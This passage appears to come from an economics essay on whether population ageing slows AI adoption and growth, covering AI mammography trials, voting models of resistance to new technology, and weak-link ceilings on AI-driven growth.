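The increase in cancers detected was similar for women of different ages. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

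The trial's main test was the rate of cancers that appeared between two screenings, shown in the third row of the table. Radiologists may have missed such cancers at the earlier screening, so the rate would rise if AI saved work by missing cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if the rate was no more than 20 percent higher than without it. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the data were consistent with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces these cancers.

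For this test, the researchers had to wait up to two years after a woman's screening to find out whether she had developed cancer. They enrolled the first women in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. Neither a better AI system nor younger radiologists could have shortened that follow-up.

Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services may consider using AI in screening. But in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness. If those results are also good, she thinks there could be a strong case for widespread use.

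How AI is used also affects the result. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system's own decisions with those of the first human reader on about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the human, but it would have called back 6.5 percent of women for more tests, compared with 5.5 percent, or between five and six extra women for each extra cancer found. A second reader might overrule some of those calls, but a health service that wants to replace a reader with AI has reason to test that arrangement separately.

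England is now testing whether AI can replace one of the two readers in breast cancer screening. The trial, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in Ghana's The New Statesman, reports that Cambridge University Hospitals was the first of 30 planned sites to recruit women. More than two million women attend screening in the UK each year, so replacing one reader for all of them would save over two million readings a year.

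Recruitment in England began more than five and a half years after Sweden's. Women in England are screened every three years, so if the researchers need to count cancers that appear between screenings, as the Swedish team did, they will have to follow women who join in 2029 until 2032.

Clinical guidelines can also limit the use of AI. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A clinic that replaces one reader with AI departs from that recommendation unless the guideline changes.

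The Royal College of Radiologists, the radiologists' professional body, has not opposed the change. Its *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the English trial but warned that the AI tool would not fix the immediate need for more radiologists. The college has an interest in saying this, but the warning is also true, because the tool will stay in a trial for three years.

Countries with much the same evidence have made different decisions about AI in breast cancer screening. Radiologists in Germany already use it in the national programme, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Ireland's health service said in October 2026 that it was "exploring" AI, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

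Germany has an older population than Britain or Ireland, and Sweden's is about as old as Britain's, so age does not explain which countries moved first. If anything, ageing pushes health services towards using AI in screening. Recent guidelines extend screening to women aged 70 to 74, which adds work for a profession that is already short of staff. The Irish health service said it was looking at AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, who take the X-rays.

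### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis needed permission from governments rather than from a profession. Demirer dates the first commercial service in the United States to 2020 at the latest. Germany authorised "Level 4" taxis, which drive themselves within approved areas, in 2025. Authorisation comes before service, so the gap between commercial services in the two countries was probably longer than five years.

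Europe was slower than the United States to get driverless taxis, and its population is older. The EU's median age has reached 45, according to the Green European Journal, about six years above the American figure. But the delay was not unusual, because Europe also lagged on technologies that needed no safety licence. By Demirer's dates, American shops adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European ones, and video streaming reached Europe five years after it started in the United States.

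Regulation still seems to slow the spread of technology in Europe. Demirer reports that European firms' use of information technology fell by about 20 percent relative to American firms after the EU's data protection law took effect. He also notes that companies have released most new AI features later in Europe because of regulation, and neither finding depends on age.

Older people may gain more than others from driverless taxis. A man of 82 who can no longer drive safely depends on relatives, buses or expensive taxis. He may distrust a driverless car, but he has a stronger reason to try one than a commuter who owns a car.

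### Voting to keep the old method

When computers could first set type, typesetters trained on the old machines delayed the change in many countries. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) uses this example to introduce a model of how a majority might vote to block a better technology.

The model builds on Chari and Hopenhayn's idea that skills are specific to one generation of technology. People live for three periods: young, middle-aged and old. Someone who spends the first two periods working with one technology can become a better-paid manager in the third. A manager earns more when more workers join her. A new technology would draw young workers away and lower her pay, so she votes for a tax so high that nobody can afford to introduce it. The young vote against the tax because they have no old skills to protect and would spend their whole careers with better technology.

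In this model, older people without special skills tend to vote with the young, because they do the same jobs as young labourers and face less competition when some of the young leave to learn a new technology. Opposition to change therefore depends on how many middle-aged and old voters have skills tied to the old method, not on age alone. The skills of the middle-aged matter most.

Krusell and Rios-Rull keep the three generations the same size, but ageing could change the result. With equal generations, the young have a third of the votes. If they all support the technology, opponents need more than three-quarters of middle-aged and old voters to win a majority. If the young shrink to a fifth of voters, opponents need only about 63 percent of the others.

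The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), produces long cycles of stagnation and growth. People who profited from the last innovation have enough political influence to get the next one prohibited, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. New technology is therefore delayed until a generation retires, as it is when experienced workers can't learn new skills, but here the law also stops younger workers from using it.

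Canton, de Groot and Nahuis argue in *Vested Interests and Resistance to Technology Adoption* (1999) that a new technology benefits all workers by lowering prices, but each worker has to spend effort learning it. Age groups that would lose on balance vote against it, and they block it if they have a majority. The published article, *Vested interests, population ageing and technology adoption* (2002), predicts that a population's age make-up affects economic growth.

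Suppose learning a new technology costs a worker a year's pay, and the lower prices it brings are then worth 4 percent of her pay each year. She needs 25 years to break even, so if workers retire at 65, those over 40 lose. In a workforce spread evenly from ages 20 to 64, they are 56 percent of workers, a majority that can block the technology. If learning costs only a tenth of a year's pay, workers break even in two and a half years, and about 6 percent oppose the technology. AI used as a tool in an existing job is closer to the second case.

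Lobbying could have the same effect as voting. *Special Interests and Technological Change* models young and old people competing to influence policymakers. The young want new technology, while the old prefer to keep getting better at using the existing one. Lobbying gives more weight than voting does to small, well-organised groups, such as a profession with a few thousand senior members, and these groups can be effective even if the population isn't ageing.

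### What retired voters have at stake

These models cover people who still work, but much of the growth in older populations is among retirees. A retired typesetter, for example, no longer earns anything from the old machines, and he benefits from cheaper printing without having to learn the new method.

Adding retired people to the last calculation changes the result. Suppose 56 of every 100 workers lose from the technology. In a country with 10 retired people per 100 workers, those 56 are a bare majority of the 110 voters. In a country with 50, roughly Japan's ratio, they have 37 percent of the vote and are outvoted. Even if the workforce there were older, with 65 of every 100 workers past the break-even age, those workers would have only 43 percent. Ageing can therefore weaken this kind of resistance as well as strengthen it. This assumes that retired people vote for lower prices, but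 they may instead side with the workers or dislike the new service themselves.

Retired people have interests that could lead them to oppose AI. They use bank branches, doctors' surgeries and telephone lines that companies might replace with software, and they may be the last to find the replacements easy to use. They can refuse a service as customers, and as voters they can also stop everyone else from having it, for instance by backing a law that requires every bank to keep human cashiers.

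### How older people have voted

The closest test of these models would be a vote on whether to allow some use of AI, with results broken down by age. The main votes so far have been on data centers. By CNBC's count, voters in ten American states decided 41 local data center measures in November 2026 and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as the news site Political Wire reported. The news outlet Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

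Official counts of a secret ballot do not record how people of different ages voted. People could also vote against a data center without being worried about their skills. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which affect a 25-year-old tenant as much as a 70-year-old homeowner. The votes could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but a company can build the data center elsewhere and sell the same service to the town that rejected it.

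Demirer presents opinion surveys from 2023 and 2024 that allow a rough comparison of attitudes to AI in the United States and several European countries. In one survey of eight countries, the share of people who agreed that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks ranged from 36 to 53 percent. Trust was low in both the United States and Europe, and he concludes that attitudes are unlikely to explain why Europeans use AI less. If older populations were much more hostile to AI, the difference between countries should have been clearer. But his charts don't separate age groups, so the views of young and old people within each country could still differ.

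Votes on other subjects show that age can matter a great deal. *Every generation votes in their own interest* (Ahlfeldt 2016) reports that in the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, a majority of pensioners voted to leave, but less than a fifth of voters aged 18 to 24 did. Ahlfeldt and his co-authors found that people tend to vote for their own interests in referendums. This puts the young at a disadvantage when a decision's costs come before its benefits, because many older voters will bear the costs but not live to see the benefits.

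New technology often has that pattern. A country that lets AI replace clerks loses those jobs at once, while the cheaper services may take years to arrive. But if AI spread faster, the benefits would come sooner and more older voters would live to enjoy them, which would weaken this reason for older people to vote against AI.

Older voters seem most likely to act together on a single issue that touches them directly. The Political Quarterly gives the example of the 2017 British general election, when a proposal to fund social care by taxing property wealth contributed to the governing Conservatives losing their majority. It also reports research suggesting that property wealth protected older voters from the possible economic costs of leaving the European Union, which left them free to vote on other grounds. Similarly, a plan to replace home visits with machines might unite pensioners against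 it, while a homeowner with a secure pension has little to fear from AI in offices and may vote on other issues.

More than half of voters in the EU are over 50, according to the Green European Journal. They can win as a majority only if they agree, but a 52-year-old accountant, a 60-year-old care manager who can't fill her vacancies and an 80-year-old who needs care want different things from AI.

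### Shortages, compensation and competition

A shortage of workers can turn older voters in favour of automation. Older people need more scans, and those waiting months for one gain from a machine that reads them. ecancer reported that the Swedish trial's researchers thought their results could justify using AI in screening, particularly because health services are short of staff. This reasoning may not extend to home care, where the survey respondents worried about losing human contact, although when no carer is available the only alternative to a machine is no care.

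Governments could also compensate people who lose from AI. Krusell and Rios-Rull acknowledge that their result depends on ruling this out. A party that promised the typesetters enough money to replace their lost wages could win their votes, and the country would still be richer. If AI cost 5 percent of workers half their pay, compensating them in full would take 2.5 percent of all wages. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would add that much in about five weeks.

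The promise has to be believable, however. Krusell and Rios-Rull defend their assumption partly on the grounds that governments can't commit to paying. A 50-year-old translator who gives up her opposition today needs the payments for fifteen years, through several elections. Once the technology is in place, she has nothing left to bargain with.

Competition is another reason that restrictions may not last. In Canton and colleagues' model, tougher competition weakens workers' resistance because workers then keep more of the gains from the new technology. The result holds only if people are fairly willing to trade leisure for goods. Foreign competition can work more directly. If a country forbids its software companies to use AI, their customers can buy from abroad within days, which gives the companies and their staff a strong reason to ask for the rule to be repealed.

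Care and screening face much less pressure from foreign competition. A woman in Dublin can't easily send her mammogram to a German clinic, and home visits can't be provided from abroad. Rules on local services can therefore stay in place for years after other countries have dropped theirs, and an ageing population spends more of its money on those services.

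## Would the limits still bind if AI did the work itself?

Age can delay the spread of AI when workers, managers or customers have to change what they do. An AI system that could do a whole job would make some of those changes unnecessary. Which ones depends on whether AI is a tool that workers learn to use, a substitute that a firm installs in place of workers, or the core of a new firm that competes with older ones.

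### A tool that each worker has to learn

Every age-related limit applies to AI as a tool. Their cost in growth depends on two rates from the earlier calculation of cohort replacement: *r*, the share of non-users who learn each year, and *n*, the new entrants each year as a share of the workforce. If AI raises the output of each worker who adopts it by half, the extra growth at the start is:

growth = 0.5 × (*r* + *n*)

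With *r* at 10 percent and *n* at 2.2 percent, growth starts at 6.1 percent a year. In an older workforce, with *n* at 1.5 percent, it starts at 5.75 percent. If no existing workers learn, the two rates fall to 1.1 and 0.75 percent. The older workforce's rate is 0.35 percentage points lower in both cases, but that gap is about a seventeenth of the younger workforce's rate when existing workers learn and nearly a third when they don't.

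The extra growth fades as fewer non-users remain. With *r* at 10 percent, it falls to about 1.3 percent a year in both workforces after ten years. The total gain can't exceed 50 percent, so a tool like this can't produce a takeoff. For growth to start at 30 percent with the same rate of learning, the tool would have to make each worker about three and a half times as productive. Growth in the older workforce would then start at about 28 percent.

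Gains at AI companies were much smaller than that in early 2026. In his interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that coding models had sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Some of its engineers no longer wrote code themselves, so reluctance to learn can't explain why the gain wasn't larger. Amodei expected the gain to keep growing as the company removed other delays in the work around coding.

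### A substitute that a firm installs

If AI does a whole job, the age of the people who used to do it no longer affects how soon a firm adopts it. A company that has AI do its invoicing doesn't need its 62-year-old clerk to learn anything. She may need years to find other work, and the economy loses what she would have produced in the meantime, but the company still sends its invoices on time.

The company still needs a manager willing to reorganise the department, and customers and regulators who accept the result. Older firms may be slower to reorganise, but in the Danish survey a firm ten years older was only about 3 percent less likely to encourage chatbot use. If 10 percent of firms hand their work to AI each year, and each then triples its output, growth starts at 20 percent. If firms are ten years older and therefore 3 percent slower to hand over their work, it starts at about 19.4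 percent.

AI that can do only part of a job may add nothing. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, gave an example in an interview with Epoch AI. Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, had to email him an explanation and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI might have written the email better and faster, but she would have had to study what it wrote before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. AI would save her no time until it could also take the call, even though a task-by-task count would suggest that it could do half her work.

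Trammell concludes that the gains from automation may come later than forecasts based on separate tasks suggest, and then more suddenly. That would make the age of the workforce less important. Older workers would lose little by ignoring a tool that could do only half their job, and they would not need to learn to use AI once it could do the whole job.

How much a firm loses by waiting to automate depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model firms that switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The switch saves nothing at first, but savings grow because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. At that rate, a firm that switched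 five years late would by then be paying about 19 percent more for the task than one that switched on time.

This estimate depends on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how many of those tasks firms had automated in each decade. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the machines' advantage fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

AI could make waiting far more expensive than this. If it can do the work of a clerk paid $40,000 a year for $2,000, a firm that waits loses $38,000 in the first year. A cautious 64-year-old owner might accept a 4 percent disadvantage until she retires, but she would find it hard to ignore a rival whose costs were a twentieth of hers.

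### The core of a new firm

That rival may be a firm that never employed any clerks. Patel suggested to Amodei that if a bank such as JPMorgan or a drug company such as Moderna didn't want to use highly capable AI systems, the systems could start their own companies. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises another Amodei essay, in which start-ups first help hesitant companies adopt AI, then replace them if that fails.

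The high wages of older workers discourage people in older economies from founding firms, but those wages would matter less to a firm with five employees and thousands of AI systems. Such a firm could also grow without recruiting, so a country would need fewer founders to change an industry.

In the earlier example, where existing firms never reorganised, firms using AI took 12 years longer to reach half of output in the older country than in the younger one. If AI let new firms grow five times as fast, they would reach half of output after about 4.6 years in the younger country and 6.9 in the older one, shrinking the gap to a little over two years.

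Customers' reluctance to switch would also hold back a new insurer run entirely by AI, but a lower price would help it win them over. Bornstein measured how often people switched between similar groceries, and people might switch much sooner to a service that was half the price.

Some new firms would also have to wait for regulators. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and that AI could overload the system with new candidates, though he expects better drugs to need smaller trials. He told Patel that he worries less about rich countries, because regulators there struggle to stop something that is clearly better and very profitable. His example was American sales of AI chips to China, which had continued although he thought the case for banning them was clear. This is weak evidence about medicine because, unlike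 the chips, a new drug stays off the market until an agency approves it.

### A fast sector beside a slow one

Firms built around AI could grow quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed. Amodei told Patel he expected AI to bring economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, short of the 30 percent mark for a takeoff. He worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it but stay near its current pace elsewhere. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos he described a "zeroth-world country" of 10 million people growing this fast while everyone else stagnated.

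Amodei thinks some places may move faster than others because they are closer to AI or have heard about it. In 2025 Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Erdil and Besiroglu expected growth to differ mainly between countries with different regulations, and to be more even within each country. They also doubted that AI would form a separate economy, because using existing suppliers and markets is cheaper than starting again. Chip factories, for example, depend on materials from around the world.

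If Amodei is right, a 25-year-old in a disconnected region would miss out as much as a 60-year-old. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, older voters could slow growth by choosing stricter rules, but they would see neighbouring countries getting richer. Erdil expects countries that let firms deploy AI freely to do better. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, whose methods almost the whole world eventually adopted.

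The effect of a fast sector on total growth depends on what it sells. Suppose it produces 5 percent of world output and grows at 50 percent a year, while the rest grows at 2 percent. World growth starts at 4.4 percent. If the sector's prices don't fall, world growth passes 30 percent after about eight and a half years, when the sector produces nearly three-fifths of world output. A takeoff would then be under way even if no firm outside the sector had adopted AI.

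But prices usually fall when something becomes abundant. If the sector's products can't easily replace what the rest of the economy makes, people will spend a shrinking share of their money on them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the sector's share of spending would fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent over the same period, and world growth would stay at about 2 percent.

Computers have followed the second path. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones making the same point about individuals, who now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s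 but are not 100 million times more productive.

AI could break this pattern if it can do what the rest of the economy does, rather than only make computing cheaper. A firm that sells finished tax returns, buildings and medical care would compete for nearly all spending. The outcome depends on how much work AI can't do and how badly the economy needs that work.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose 80 percent of spending goes on work that AI can do, and 20 percent on weak links, the work that only people can do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output relative to its starting level is:

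output = 1 / (0.8/*x* + 0.2/*y*)

Here *x* is the amount of automated work and *y* the amount of human work, both relative to their starting levels. At the start, *x*, *y* and output are all 1. If *y* stays at 1, output rises to 3.6 when *x* reaches 10 and to 4.8 when *x* reaches 100. However large *x* becomes, output can't rise above 1/0.2, or five times its starting level.

This assumes that the people whose work AI took over do no other work. If they all moved into the human part, and needed only their own labour to do it, that part would have five times as many workers. *Y* would rise to 5, and the ceiling would be 25 times the starting level.

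Jones and Tonetti derive the general version. If *m* is the share of spending that stays unautomated and *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity, then:

ceiling = (1/*m*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

If every worker moves into the human part, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − *σ*). The ceiling exists only when *σ* is below 1. The formula also gives the 26 percent limit in the earlier example of code and human review.

The table shows the ceilings when *m* is 20 percent, as multiples of the starting level of output.

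| Elasticity of substitution | No workers move | All workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 625 | 3,125 |

The elasticity matters a great deal, but economists can't observe it directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the studies also count cases in which firms switched a task to machines, which their model accounts for separately. On that evidence, 0.8 looks too high.

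At an elasticity of 0.3, even very capable AI adds little by itself. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, including everything people do at a computer, output would rise by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by half. History fits the idea of weak links, as far as their measure of automation can show. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, and slow firms delay that step.

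### How age changes the ceiling

The difference between the two columns of the table depends on workers changing jobs, which older workers do less often. If workers over 45 make up 45 percent of the workforce and none of them move into the human part after losing their work to AI, that part ends up with 64 percent of all workers instead of 100 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is then 16 times the starting level instead of 25. If workers over 45 made up 55 percent of the workforce, the ceiling would be 14 times the starting level.

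This loss is temporary, because cohort replacement would gradually fill the jobs in the human part and raise the ceiling towards 25.

An older population also spends more on care, which could raise the unautomated share, *m*. Jones and Tonetti give the example of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, which they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades. If only health and care stayed unautomated, the elasticity were 0.5 and no workers moved, then raising their share of spending from 7 to 8 percent, as ageing does in the earlier example, would lower the ceiling from about 14 times the starting level to 12.5 times. Reaching the ceiling within ten years would take growth of about 30 percent a year with a 7 percent share and 29 percent with an 8 percent share.

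Care is a more serious obstacle at an elasticity of 0.3. With care at 7 percent of spending, output could at most triple unless workers moved into care. Few 55-year-old accountants are likely to become night carers, however good the pay, so displaced workers' age could matter.

### A ceiling is not a speed limit

Once adoption is fast enough to make growth fast, the ceiling determines how long that growth can last. At 30 percent a year, output would reach a twofold ceiling in 2.6 years, a fivefold ceiling in about six and a 25-fold ceiling in about twelve. A twofold ceiling would end a takeoff soon after it began, but a 25-fold ceiling would allow one that transformed the world economy.

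In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, whether machines eventually do all the work makes little difference to growth at first. They compare an economy in which people always do some of the work, one in which machines eventually do all of it, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, all three economies grow at almost the same rate for about 75 years. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without any acceleration.

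If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth in the model passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential work always needs people. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means only that the model has no remaining limit on growth.

These numbers come from a preliminary draft and have changed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the paper as finding output 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. All of these figures show growth speeding up, but slowly.

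The model has no ages in it, but it does have population growth. When automation feeds back on itself only moderately, growth in the long run is:

growth = Φ × *p* / (1 − Φ)

*p* is the yearly population growth rate, and Φ (phi) measures how strongly each round of automation and new ideas speeds up the next. For American business as a whole, Φ comes out at 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, although the economy approaches that rate very slowly. With the 0.25 percent growth in the world's workforce assumed in GATE, long-run growth is less than 5 percent a year.

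If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti calculate a value of 2.06 when every machine improves like a computer. A shrinking population would therefore matter a great deal if AI continued the historical pattern, but very little if it didn't. The formula depends on the number of people, not their ages. New ideas also cross borders, so one country's falling birth rate would matter less than the world's.

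Age structure therefore delays the gains from AI without permanently lowering what the economy could produce, so it matters more for near-term forecasts. A five-year delay would hardly change a forecast for 2100, but it could rule out 30 percent growth by 2030.

### Would the slow part shrink or persist?

People who expect very fast growth can reply that the unautomated share won't stay at 20 percent. As output rises, so does pay for the remaining human work, which makes automating it more profitable. If the share fell to 2 percent, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from five times the starting level to 50, without any workers moving. Jones and Tonetti accept the principle, and in their simulations the feedback between automation and ideas eventually overcomes the limit unless some work can never be automated. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly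 because automation would come earlier than Jones allows.

Even the dementia patient's night carer might be only a temporary exception, because if robots did the caring too, the carers' age would no longer matter. Amodei told Patel that highly capable AI would revolutionise robotics, and that this might add another year or two. Erdil noted that China grew by around 10 percent a year by building up capital and adopting new technology, without a huge increase in its workforce. AI would add workers as well as machines.

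The limits could still bind because the large gains may depend on the last tasks to be automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output. Those last tasks would probably include ones that need someone's permission or trust, such as prescribing drugs, looking after frail people and signing off accounts. A robot that could turn a patient in bed safely would still need a regulator's approval and the patient's consent. In an older country, more of those patients are over 80, and more of the voters who decide what regulators may approve are old.

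Trammell adds that measured growth could stay moderate even after full automation. GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. Products that become almost free count for less, as food does now, and spending moves to newer things that are still hard to make. He doesn't think this would keep growth near today's rate for good, and thinks growth will more likely than not reach ten times its current rate within 50 years.

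The date of full automation would also determine which generations decide whether to hand work over to AI. In the 2025 interview, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Amodei's hunch in 2026 was one to three years. A manager who was 45 in 2026 will be 64 in 2045 and close to retirement, and her colleagues will have used AI for most of their careers. If Amodei is right, she will still be in her forties when full automation arrives, and most of the people making the decision will have built their careers without AI.
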